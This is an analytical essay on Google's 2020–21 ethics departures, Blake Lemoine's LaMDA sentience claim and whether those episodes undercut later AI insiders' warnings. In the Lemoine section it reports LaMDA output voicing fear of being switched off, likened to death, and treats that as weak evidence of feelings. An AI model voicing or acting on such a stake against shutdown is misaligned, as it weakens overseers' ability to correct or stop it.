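# Earlier AI Insider Claims and the Credibility of Later Warnings: The LaMDA Sentience Claim and the Google Ethics Departures

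## The two episodes at Google and the people in them

Between December 2020 and July 2022, Google parted with three employees who had raised alarms about its language software. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led the company's Ethical AI team, left within three months of each other after a dispute over a research paper on the dangers of such software. Both say Google pushed them out. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer, lost his job after telling the Washington Post that LaMDA, a Google chatbot system, was sentient. All three are AI insiders, meaning current or former employees of an AI company who speak publicly from knowledge gained there.

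Other insiders have since issued warnings, some about harms that AI already causes and others about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control and kills or disempowers humanity. Observers disagree about how the Google cases affected people's willingness to listen to those later insiders. Although both episodes happened at Google, they had less in common than one might expect.

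### Language models and the Ethical AI team

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can write and converse by repeating that prediction. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the first episode, similarly defines one as a system that estimates how likely a word or character is, given the text before it or around it. The paper lists Google's BERT, from 2019, as having about 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learning from 16 gigabytes of text. Google's Switch-C, two years later, had about 1.6 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes. Google had a large commercial stake in the technology. BERT helped to run its search engine, and *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* (Kahn, 2020) explains that BERT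 worked best on processors that only Google's cloud customers could rent.

An AI ethics team studies how AI systems affect people. Most of its work concerns present harms, those that AI systems or their uses already cause, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuses and military use. Mitchell set up Google's team in late 2017. Its main job was research, but she also wanted to change products. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), the fullest chronology of the affair, lists some successes. The team noticed that Gmail's suggested replies assumed "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A member spoke quietly to an engineer on the product, and Gmail eventually dropped the gendered pronouns. The team also invented Model Cards, short summaries of where an algorithm works well and where it tends to fail, which Google's cloud division adopted. It also helped persuade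 Google to limit a face-recognition service to public figures and vetted media customers, at some cost in revenue.

Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Earlier that year she and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had published tests of commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The software was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Gebru had also co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field. By late 2020 she and Mitchell had a team of about twelve, including social scientists, and had long complained to management about how Google treated women and Black employees.

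### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students. The paper surveys other people's findings, with 128 references in the draft, and reports no new experiments. It raises four main concerns.

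Bender and her co-authors begin with the environmental harm of training large models. They cite an estimate that training one model, together with an automated search for its best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. They argue that wealthy organisations get most of the benefits, while climate damage reaches poor communities first.

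"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" spends more pages on the training text. Developers gather more of it than anyone can inspect, and its size does not make it representative. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a survey of Reddit's American users found that 67 percent were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the text can make matters worse. One filter discards any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex, which removes some of what gay and transgender people write for one another. A model trained on the remainder repeats its slurs and stereotypes. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as developers can afford to document.

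Bender and colleagues also complain that rising scores on language tests lead researchers to waste effort on systems that handle the form of language instead of working on meaning.

The last worry bears directly on the LaMDA case. When people read fluent text, they imagine an author with beliefs and intentions, even when nobody wrote it. The paper describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches word sequences together by their probabilities, without reference to meaning, which the reader then supplies. The resulting dangers include mass-produced extremist propaganda and translations that are fluent but wrong. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper ends by calling work on synthetic human behaviour a bright line, where developers need to understand the effects before they go ahead.

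Little of this was new in 2020. Kahn pointed out that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3, its large model of that year, had a section on bias and environmental harm. Simonite reported that one academic who saw the submitted version found it "middle of the road".

### How Gebru left

Gebru told Google's communications department about the paper, and in the autumn she mentioned it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, who replied that he would learn from reading it. The draft went to a conference. On Thursday 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called a video meeting at a few hours' notice. She gave Gebru about a week to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

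Gebru asked what was wrong with the paper. Kacholia had given Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections with instructions to read it to her but not send it, and he read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper handled some topics casually and was too bleak overall, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply in which she asked how she might revise the paper. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia responded on Monday 30 November without addressing the reply, and wanted confirmation that the paper had been withdrawn or the names removed.

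On Tuesday Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to steady her team. The second went to an internal list for women in Google Brain, the company's best-known AI lab, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents changed nothing, described the order to retract the paper as silencing, and suggested that they seek pressure from outside the company.

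Kacholia replied on the evening of Wednesday 2 December that Google would not accept Gebru's terms, that her employment would end sooner than she had proposed, and that parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. By then, one of Gebru's staff had messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. Dean wrote to employees the next morning, and his account differs from Gebru's on almost every important point.

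| Point | Gebru's account | Dean's account |
|---|---|---|
| End of employment | Google fired her. She had set conditions and wanted to discuss a leaving date, and had not resigned. | She wrote that she would leave unless Google met her demands, and Google accepted her resignation. |
| Internal review | Policy and communications staff knew of the paper before anyone wrote it, and more than 30 researchers received it for comment. The later review was secret and irregular. | Google requires two weeks for review. The authors gave one day and submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. |
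| Quality of the paper | The authors consulted widely and stood ready to revise. | It ignored newer work on efficient models and on reducing bias. |
| Email to colleagues | Diversity paperwork is useless while leaders answer to nobody. | It told hundreds of people to stop important diversity work. |

Both sides agree that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, as Fortune noted at the time, and that she named conditions for staying. The dispute over "fired" and "resigned" is therefore narrower than it sounds. Gebru denied that she had offered her resignation, as VentureBeat reported, but she had offered to leave at a later date if talks failed. Google ended the talks and chose an immediate date. Kacholia's complaint about the email to colleagues reads like discipline, which fits a dismissal better than a politely accepted resignation, though Google has continued to call it a resignation.

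Dean's criticism of the paper's quality is less convincing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reported that the draft did mention research on smaller models and on measuring bias, and argued that such efforts fell short. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for their coverage of the literature. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Even if Dean was right about the missing references, researchers normally add them in a revision. The timing of the review is harder to judge from outside, though Dean acknowledged in his email that somebody at Google had approved the paper for submission.

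Nobody has established who decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not know, and that she doubted the paper alone explained the outcome. Simonite reports two explanations besides Dean's, that the work came too close to search and advertising or that other "responsible AI" teams resented the intrusion. According to Google, managers did not explain their objections to Gebru more openly because they feared she would spread the feedback around the company. One later complaint supports her account of interference. After her departure, Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, wrote to colleagues that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's technology.

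The paper came out in March 2021 with no Google affiliation. Three of the Google authors were missing from the byline, and a fourth appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender (2022) names all seven authors in the slides for her talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*: herself, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

### Mitchell's dismissal, and the people who followed

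Mitchell believed that the sexism and racism she and Gebru had complained of for years had played a part in Gebru's exit. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to pull notes from her company email account about incidents she considered discriminatory. On 20 January 2021 Google suspended her, saying that she had triggered a security system. That month she also posted a sarcastic tweet about the company's habit of alienating Black women, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

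Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. It cited several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Google announced the firing one day after putting Marian Croak, one of its few Black executives, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, AFP reported. Mitchell's lawyers said the company had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. In a tweet quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), Mitchell wrote that Google was increasingly punishing her team for the trauma that Gebru's firing had caused.

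The accounts are compatible. A script that gathers notes about discrimination may well also collect colleagues' private data, and a company may enforce a real rule against an employee it is glad to lose. The motive remains in dispute, as does whether Google would have gone as far with an employee who had caused it less trouble.

David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, quit publicly over the treatment of Gebru. Bengio had managed both women and, by Gebru's account, was horrified by the affair. He left after 14 years and joined Apple. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest. Dean later told staff he was sorry the company had not handled Gebru's exit more sensitively, though he did not withdraw the claim that she had resigned. He also announced that progress on diversity would count in senior executives' performance reviews.

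### Lemoine and LaMDA

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was Google's system for building chatbots. In 2021, the company's chief executive presented it to developers, along with plans to put it into search and other products. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* explains that LaMDA rated possible replies and returned the one with the highest score. Google's Responsible AI group tested chatbots built on LaMDA for hate speech and other toxic output.

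Lemoine worked in that group. He had spent most of his seven years at Google on search and personalisation, and had helped develop an algorithm for removing bias from machine-learning systems. He moved to Responsible AI during the pandemic because he wanted work of more obvious public benefit. Most of what the public first learned about him came from the Washington Post story, Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), which describes him as an ordained Christian mystic priest and army veteran. Mitchell used to send him new colleagues interested in ethics because she considered him "Google's conscience".

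In the autumn of 2021 Lemoine signed up to test whether LaMDA would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. When the conversation turned to religion, some of the program's replies were about its rights and personhood, and he pursued the subject. An exchange about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics affected him strongly. The law requires a robot to protect itself unless that conflicts with human orders or safety, and Lemoine objected that it makes robots into slaves. The program's reply was a question about whether a butler is a slave. He answered that butlers earn wages, and the next reply was that an AI does not need money. He took this for self-awareness about LaMDA's needs.

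In April 2022 he sent senior executives a document whose title was a question. Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, conceded that nobody could yet answer it definitively and argued that Google should take it seriously. Sentience means the capacity to have feelings or experiences. The document slides between that, consciousness and being a person, and much of the later debate did the same. Its main exhibit is a transcript, and he drew three sorts of evidence from it:

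- The program used language in ways that he thought no earlier system had managed. It interpreted *Les Misérables* and a Zen koan, and composed a fable in which a wise old owl protects the other animals.
- It produced descriptions of joy, sadness, anger and loneliness, along with a deep fear of someone switching it off, which it likened to death.
- It produced accounts of an inner life, with daily meditation, worries about the future and a soul that had developed over time.

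Lemoine told Tiku that he knows a person when he talks to one. He said he had concluded as a priest that LaMDA was a person and only afterwards tried to prove it by experiment, so his conviction did not come from the transcript.

According to a note at the end of the document, Lemoine and a collaborator assembled the transcript from nine conversations from two days in March. They changed the order of some exchanges and edited some of their own prompts, marking those edits. They kept the program's replies verbatim but sometimes joined several into one. The public version, which Lemoine released that June, mentions the merging and the edited prompts and says the editors never changed LaMDA's responses. The internal document linked to the raw dialogues, but the public version, judging by its introduction, did not give people outside Google access to them.

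 Colleagues could therefore compare the edited interview with the originals, while most newspaper readers had only the interview.

Two executives, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, looked into Lemoine's claim and dismissed it. A Google spokesman said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, and lots of evidence against it. Agüera y Arcas was open to the idea of machine consciousness, and wrote in the Economist in the same week as the Post story that neural networks were striding towards it.

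Lemoine brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he regarded as unethical conduct at Google. He later disputed part of this, saying that the chatbot had asked for an attorney and he had merely made the introduction, according to *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022). On Monday 6 June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 people that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take care of it, but nobody replied. The Post published its story on Saturday 11 June. By Tiku's account, he went public after the suspension, though some later reports said Google had suspended him for publishing the transcript. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous*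 (Kahn, 2022) reported that almost all AI researchers rejected the claim. Google fired him in July.

### Why a chatbot's report of feelings is weak evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only so far as it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Probability theory puts this as a rule for updating odds:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if it has feelings) ÷ P(report if it has none)

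A language model is likely to say it has feelings whether or not it does, because it has learned to continue text written by people. People often write about joy, loneliness and the fear of death, and novelists have written many robots that plead for their lives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a machine with feelings would give Lemoine's answers 95 percent of the time and a machine without them 90 percent. A reader who started with a 1 percent estimate that LaMDA had feelings would end barely above 1 percent. "I'm sad" is stronger evidence when a human says it, because listeners already know that people have feelings and that their speech usually reflects them.

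Lemoine's leading questions further weakened the transcript as evidence. Early on, he wrote that he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. Agreement is the natural continuation of such a question. Tiku's first attempt came close to a control. She asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it replied that it did not and was an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the robot she wanted. He may have been right, but if LaMDA's replies follow the questioner's expectations, its agreement with him is no better as evidence than its denial to her.

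Anyone could check some of the program's statements. Asked what gave it pleasure, it answered that it enjoyed time with friends and family. When Lemoine himself raised its habit of describing events that could not have happened, such as being in a classroom, it said it was trying to empathise. It also said, as proof of its emotions, that an inspection of its code would find variables that keep track of them. Lemoine replied that the code was largely a neural network with billions of weights, in which nobody knew how to find a feeling. More than once he raised the right objection, asking how he could tell that it was not just producing the words, but he put the question to the program, and its answer was more text of the kind he was questioning.

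All this removes a reason to believe that LaMDA had feelings, but it does not show that LaMDA had none. Neither does the spokesman's main argument to Tiku, that such systems imitate exchanges found in millions of sentences. The case against the transcript does not depend on the stronger claim by Bender and colleagues that language models have no access to meaning. A system could understand the word "sad" and still output "I am sad" only because it fit the conversation.

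Mitchell read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program. She told Tiku that human minds are very good at constructing realities that a larger set of facts does not support. She and Gebru had warned of this illusion in the paper that preceded their exits, so a central figure in the ethics departures was also an early critic of the LaMDA claim.

### What each of them claimed

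Lemoine's best-known claim was that LaMDA was sentient. There was no accepted test for sentience, as he admitted in his own document. His position at Google gave him access to the program and the logs, but no way to detect experience in them. Gebru and Mitchell made claims about what a product and a company do, which outsiders can check by counting the slurs in a model's output, estimating the electricity that training uses, or reading the leaked emails. The two women also had firsthand knowledge of how Google handled the paper.

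Lemoine's concerns overlapped somewhat with Gebru's. After his dismissal he also complained, Fortune (2022) reported, that the chatbot was biased against some races and religions, and that its builders could not see the problem because they had never been poor or lived in communities of colour. Far fewer people remember this complaint than his claim that LaMDA was sentient, but it concerned a present harm of the kind Google had asked him to look for, and Gebru might have made the same complaint.

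Three views compete about what these episodes did to the AI insiders who came later:

- The sentience claim taught audiences to discount AI insiders, that is, to give a warning less weight because of who gives it, before looking at its content.
- Audiences split by the kind of harm alleged, so that an insider's credibility came to depend on whether the warning concerned present harms or the future behaviour of advanced AI.
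- The damage to later insiders was small, or it did not last.

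## The view that the sentience claim taught people to discount AI insiders

Most people knew little about AI companies in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced the public to large language models. Lemoine was probably the first AI insider many newspaper readers had heard of, and nearly every expert who commented told them he was wrong. According to the discounting view, readers then learned to disbelieve claims that began "a Google engineer says", and his mistake made them less likely to believe people who later left Google, OpenAI or Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) with warnings of their own.

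Listeners could reason this way without being foolish. Someone who cannot judge a technical claim has to judge the person making it, and may ask how often people of that kind have been right before:

trust = remembered insiders who were right ÷ all remembered insiders

If a listener starts with the same trust as someone who has seen two insiders, one right and one wrong, her trust is 50 percent, and another wrong insider lowers it to 33 percent. If she instead remembers twenty insiders, ten of them right, another wrong one lowers her trust only from 50 to 48 percent. A mistake therefore lowers trust most when the audience has seen few insiders, as in 2022.

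The argument has four steps:

1. Many people heard Lemoine's claim.
2. They judged it false.
3. They remembered him as typical of AI insiders.
4. They believed later insiders less than they would have if he had never spoken.

There is plenty of evidence that people heard the claim and rejected it. The evidence that they generalised from it is much thinner.

### The ridicule of June 2022

Within a week, the philosopher Robert Long wrote on his blog, Experience Machines, that the story had reached mainstream awareness in a way few AI stories do.

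Gary Marcus, a former psychology professor at New York University and a leading critic of current AI methods, wrote *Nonsense on Stilts* (2022), and others repeated the phrase in its title. He denied that LaMDA was even slightly sentient. He first criticized Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president more senior than Lemoine, who had told the *Economist* that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. Marcus called that nonsense too.

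Kahn collected several comparisons that other researchers made at the time. David Pfau of DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, predicted that people would one day tell stories about the belief in intelligent language models as they now do about the belief that cameras steal souls. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, likened Lemoine's claims to a dog hearing a gramophone and thinking its master is inside.

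In The Stanford Daily's *Is Google's AI sentient?* (2022), Yoav Shoham, a former director of the university's AI laboratory, compared LaMDA to his toaster. John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, thought that the program lacked the physiology to feel anything. He called the Washington Post's story "pure clickbait" and thought the Post ran it because, "for the time being", it could put a "Google engineer" in the headline. That remark comes close to the discounting view, because Etchemendy saw that the job title made an absurd claim newsworthy and seems to have expected the effect to wear off.

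Google accused Lemoine of "anthropomorphizing" its chatbots, according to Fortune (2023), and The Stanford Daily reported that the company had reviewed LaMDA internally 11 times. Independent experts agreed with Google, so readers had little cause to suspect a cover-up, even though an employer has obvious reasons to contradict a troublesome employee.

Some headlines were as rude as the tweets, such as The Daily Beast's *Stop Saying That Google's AI Is Sentient, You Dupes*. Vice described Google's AI as biased and terrible but not sentient. Know Your Meme's *LaMDA / Google Sentient AI* records a tweet about Lemoine's gullibility that got nearly 9,000 likes within a day, and a parody of his transcripts that got nearly 2,000. Lemoine's own tweet comparing LaMDA to a child got about 1,800 in two days. The AI researcher Julian Togelius posted a picture captioned "Google Researcher discovers sentient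 AI", which a linguist put at the top of Language Log's *Sentient AI*. The caption made a joke of the headline's form, and more than anything else from that month, it looks like the cue that the discounting view describes.

*How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* (Guterl, 2022) described the reaction to Lemoine's claim as a mix of fascination and scepticism, with some of the mockery usually reserved for people who report UFOs. Guterl interviewed Lemoine for Newsweek and did not find him disconnected from reality.

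### What people argued on Twitter

CASTAC's *LaMDA and the Limits of Sentience*, a post on a blog run by anthropologists of science and technology, examined the popular reaction by looking at how people argued in tweets that used the word "sentience." Many of the tweeters used the word as loosely as Lemoine had.

They report that most of the tweets were derisive and dismissed any possibility that LaMDA or a similar system could be or become sentient. Some of the arguments, such as Brynjolfsson's dog comparison, made believers look credulous. Others described the program as a mechanism that rearranges human text without understanding it. Marcus mocked LaMDA's talk of joy and family, and remarked that if it were sentient, it would be a sociopath. But some people admired Lemoine's conviction, and a "Free LaMDA" petition demanded rights for the program.

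The CASTAC writers argue that the sceptics' arguments all rest on ableist ideas of what a human is. Some of the tweets did describe LaMDA's output as mere repetition without meaning, which is how people have long described autistic speech. But not all the sceptics' arguments rest on such ideas. Richard Fikes, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, objected that Lemoine had asked leading questions, and that objection does not depend on any idea of what a human is.

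The sample is weak evidence about credibility. The CASTAC writers do not state how many tweets they read, over what period, or how they sorted them, so "most" could describe forty tweets or four thousand. Choosing tweets by the word "sentience" favours people who wanted to argue about the concept and misses those who only joked about Google engineers. Twitter users were also not representative of the public. More importantly, the tweets were about the status of a machine. A person who laughed at the idea of a sentient LaMDA might still have believed a Google employee who described a skipped safety test. Tweets from 2022 also cannot show how the same people judged an insider two or four years later.

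A minority took the question seriously, usually without accepting Lemoine's answer. Long thought the evidence for LaMDA's sentience was weak, but he objected when Marcus wrote that nobody should waste time wondering whether anything people then knew how to build was sentient. He cited the philosopher Regina Rini, who partly defended Lemoine, and the writer Erik Hoel, who argued that people are very bad at judging which things are sentient. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh held that nobody really knows whether LaMDA is sentient because nobody knows what sentience is. Inframethodology's *Sentience on Stilts* quotes this position and finds it strange.

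### Whether the critics attacked Lemoine's reasoning or his standing

Most of the experts criticised Lemoine's reasoning. Laura Edelson, a computer security researcher at New York University, told the Daily Beast that fluent sentences do not prove sentience, and Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, blamed the same kind of illusion Mitchell had described. Neither criticism implies that Google's engineers are dishonest or poorly informed, so anyone who followed the arguments had no reason to trust the next insider less.

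This is a good objection, though it assumes a careful audience. Many people saw only a headline with a job title in it, or the tweet about Lemoine's gullibility, which didn't address his argument. Some experts did discuss how much the title should count. Steven Novella (2022), a neurologist who blogs about scientific scepticism, found it somewhat surprising that a chatbot had fooled a software engineer, but added that technical skill does not make someone a critical thinker or an expert in psychology. Novella's point is fair, but it gives a reason to doubt engineers about consciousness, not about whether their employer ran a test or ignored its result, which their jobs let them see.

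Many of Lemoine's critics were also insiders. Pfau worked for DeepMind. Miles Brundage, who worked on governance at OpenAI, described Lemoine's belief as a wake-up call about how easily people confuse intelligence with consciousness. Google's ethicists and technologists had rejected the claim before the public heard of it. Readers who followed the whole affair saw one insider make a wild claim and his peers correct him, which gave them little reason to distrust AI insiders as a group.

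Some critics did distrust AI insiders as a group, but they suspected them of hype. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that large neural networks might be slightly conscious. Long recalled that many people accused him of stoking excitement to make OpenAI more profitable. Emily Bender made the same complaint in the LaMDA debate, mocking Brundage for supposing that his employer's talk of human-level AI had no influence on people like Lemoine. Critics had voiced this suspicion four months before the Post story appeared, so Lemoine cannot have caused it.

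### Whether people took Lemoine as typical

Lemoine could damage other insiders' credibility only if audiences saw him as an AI insider, rather than as an eccentric or someone who thinks chatbots are alive. A few news reports did group him with other insiders. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. CNN's report, carried by WHDH, noted that he was not the first Google employee to raise a red flag. It cited the engineer who had claimed an AI system was sentient, and added that many in the field had pushed back strongly on the claim. Readers could have taken this as a reason to doubt Hinton, though the reporter did not present it that way.

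Lemoine was also still in the news. In March 2023, Fortune reported his alarm about Microsoft's new chatbot in Bove (2023), *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*. This is consistent with the view in that his name was still familiar, as it would have to be to keep prompting disbelief. But it also counts against the view, because an editor who thought readers had dismissed him would have had little reason to print his next warning.

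People could also see Gebru, rather than Lemoine, as the typical AI insider. According to The Daily Dot, when Hinton left, many people in technology pointed to earlier insiders who had spoken up while still in their jobs, especially women, and above all Gebru. Kahn had argued in 2022 that the press cared about Lemoine partly because the Gebru and Mitchell firings had taught it to treat trouble among Google's AI staff as news. For anyone who already knew of Gebru, Lemoine was not the first AI insider, so the argument that he gave insiders a bad first impression applies less.

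By 2026, many more AI insiders had issued warnings. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) listed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the industry was "gambling with our lives", alongside earlier departures and an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed. The list doesn't include Lemoine, but this is only modest evidence that people had forgotten him, since Lichtenberg was counting safety warnings made since 2023, which would exclude a sentience claim from 2022.

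### Later writers who cite Lemoine

If people had come to associate "Google engineer" with false alarms, those who wanted to dismiss a later insider could do so by mentioning Lemoine. They seldom seem to do this. A limited search found no official or company using his name dismissively. It found two commentators who did, only one of them in response to an insider's warning.

In September 2026 The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, published a commentary about Coxon. Near the end, the writer recalls Lemoine, calls his claim "total nonsense" and concludes that "the guy was just deranged". The writer then cites Hinton's failed forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete as a second example of an extreme prediction. But most of the commentary makes a different case against Coxon. The writer stresses that Coxon had spent only a few months at Anthropic, suggests he may still have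 a financial interest in AI companies, and suspects Anthropic of seeking regulation that would cripple its competitors. None of these arguments depends on Lemoine. The writer also says that the public and the government should take people who build AI seriously when they warn of catastrophe.

The other dismissive use of the LaMDA claim is in Marcus's *New adventures in AI hype* (2025), written after a New York Times columnist wrote about Anthropic's research into the welfare of its models. Marcus told readers to replace "LaMDA" with "Claude" in his old post because, he said, every word still applied. He was criticising a journalist and a company's research programme for an idea he had rejected before, and he suspected Anthropic of promoting it to make its product look clever.

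Other sceptics could have made the comparison with LaMDA but instead raised objections about evidence, judgement and motive that didn't depend on it. Marcus himself responded to Coxon by saying that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". On PBS, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling", meaning trying to convince customers that the companies' products might cause devastation. When a group of OpenAI insiders went public in 2024, Sherwood News complained that their allegations were short on specifics.

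The public record contains very little of the evidence one would expect if the discounting view were correct. The scarcity of citations does not settle the matter, though, because a prejudice can influence people who never name its source, and readers who ignore a warning leave no record of why.

The last step of the argument, that audiences believed later insiders less because of Lemoine, is even harder to support. Showing it would require comparing people who knew of him with similar people who did not, and none of this commentary does that. Lichtenberg reports view counts for posts by three departing safety-minded insiders: about 6.1 million for Jan Leike (OpenAI, May 2024), 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic, February 2026) and over 100 million within days for Coxon (September 2026). Views do not measure belief, and Lichtenberg warns that true and false claims can spread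 in the same way. All three insiders spoke after Lemoine, so his case cannot explain why one of them reached a hundred times the audience of another. At most, it could have lowered all three figures by some unknown amount.

### Damage to the subject, and fear of speaking

The best-known statement of something like the discounting view is about topics rather than insiders. *The Lemoine Effect* is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It proposes that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and that others correctly dismiss it. The issue is then hard to raise again, even when the technology has improved, because society has learned not to take it seriously.

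On this account, the sentience claim discredited the subject of machine consciousness, so the speaker hardly matters. A professor or journalist who raised machine consciousness after 2022 would meet the same resistance as an engineer, but an engineer who warned about cyberattacks would not. If the claim had discredited insiders instead, the engineer would lose credibility on every topic and the professor on none. What Marcus wrote in 2025 fits the first explanation much better.

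Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that illustrates this view more than it tests it. They point out that AI companies responded to chatbots' claims of consciousness by instructing their models not to make such claims confidently, and did nothing about whatever might underlie them. Companies might respond this way because the topic had been discredited, but they would also do so if they thought the question was open and did not want their products to mislead people.

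The subject probably did suffer damage, but people have since revisited it. In a Ukrainian article on Lemoine's warning (Syzov, 2026), Lucius Caviola, a Cambridge professor who studies the question, recalled that everyone had thought Lemoine was crazy and said that Google itself now has researchers working on AI consciousness. Kahn, who had reported the ridicule in 2022, returned to Lemoine in *We should have seen 'seemingly-conscious AI' coming* (2025), describing him as an early case of a belief that was spreading.

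Lemoine's treatment may also have frightened other employees into silence. That would be a serious harm, but a different one from lost credibility, because the public would hear fewer warnings but might believe them as readily as before.

The insiders who have described their fears mostly cite contracts and money. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained of broad confidentiality agreements and asked companies not to retaliate against critics, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose departure from OpenAI led to the letter, had risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Fear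 of ridicule may have affected the signatories more than they said, since people rarely admit in an open letter that they are afraid of looking foolish.

Insiders who accept such losses may even be easier to believe. Coxon made this argument, telling Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from talking up the company's value.

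## The view that audiences split by the kind of harm alleged

On this view, AI insiders have separate reputations with separate audiences, whereas on the discounting view they share one reputation that any of them can spoil for the rest. People who worry about present harms trust insiders who report those harms and suspect the others of hype, while people who worry about extinction risk trust insiders who share that fear and consider a complaint about biased chatbots minor by comparison. If this is right, Lemoine did not damage Gebru's credibility and may have helped it, but he made her supporters quicker to dismiss anyone who seemed to think software had a mind or a will.

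The evidence for this view comes from a small number of unusually opinionated researchers, campaigners and journalists. But reporters call them for comment, so their quarrels reach people who have never taken a side.

It is easy to show that such camps exist, but harder to show that the Google episodes created them, because Gebru had separated the two concerns long before. Simonite quotes a Facebook post that Gebru wrote after a 2016 conference, where she had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees. "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," she wrote. She was worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. She had not yet worked at Google, so the episodes there can at most have hardened an existing division.

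### Support for Gebru, ridicule for Lemoine

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) reports that just under 7,000 people, 2,695 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting Gebru by 1 February 2021. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. The conference that had accepted "Stochastic Parrots" dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, who studies AI's social effects at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. In May 2021, Jeff Dean admitted that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

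Lemoine asked colleagues to take care of LaMDA, but none replied. The Daily Beast treated his claim as harmful in itself because it added to misinformation about what AI can do.

Gebru was also criticised. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and gave an example from the summer of 2020. After a male colleague posted an enthusiastic message about a new text generator to an internal mailing list, Gebru replied with a prominent woman's warning that such systems sometimes produce racist and sexist language. Others carried on the discussion without mentioning her reply. She told them off for ignoring her, and a long argument about racism and sexism followed. The researcher said such incidents made some people avoid her or certain technical topics. Gebru thought the argument had been productive. She had earlier told MIT Technology Review that managers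 see someone like her as a troublemaker for being loud, and then see anyone who defends her as a problem too.

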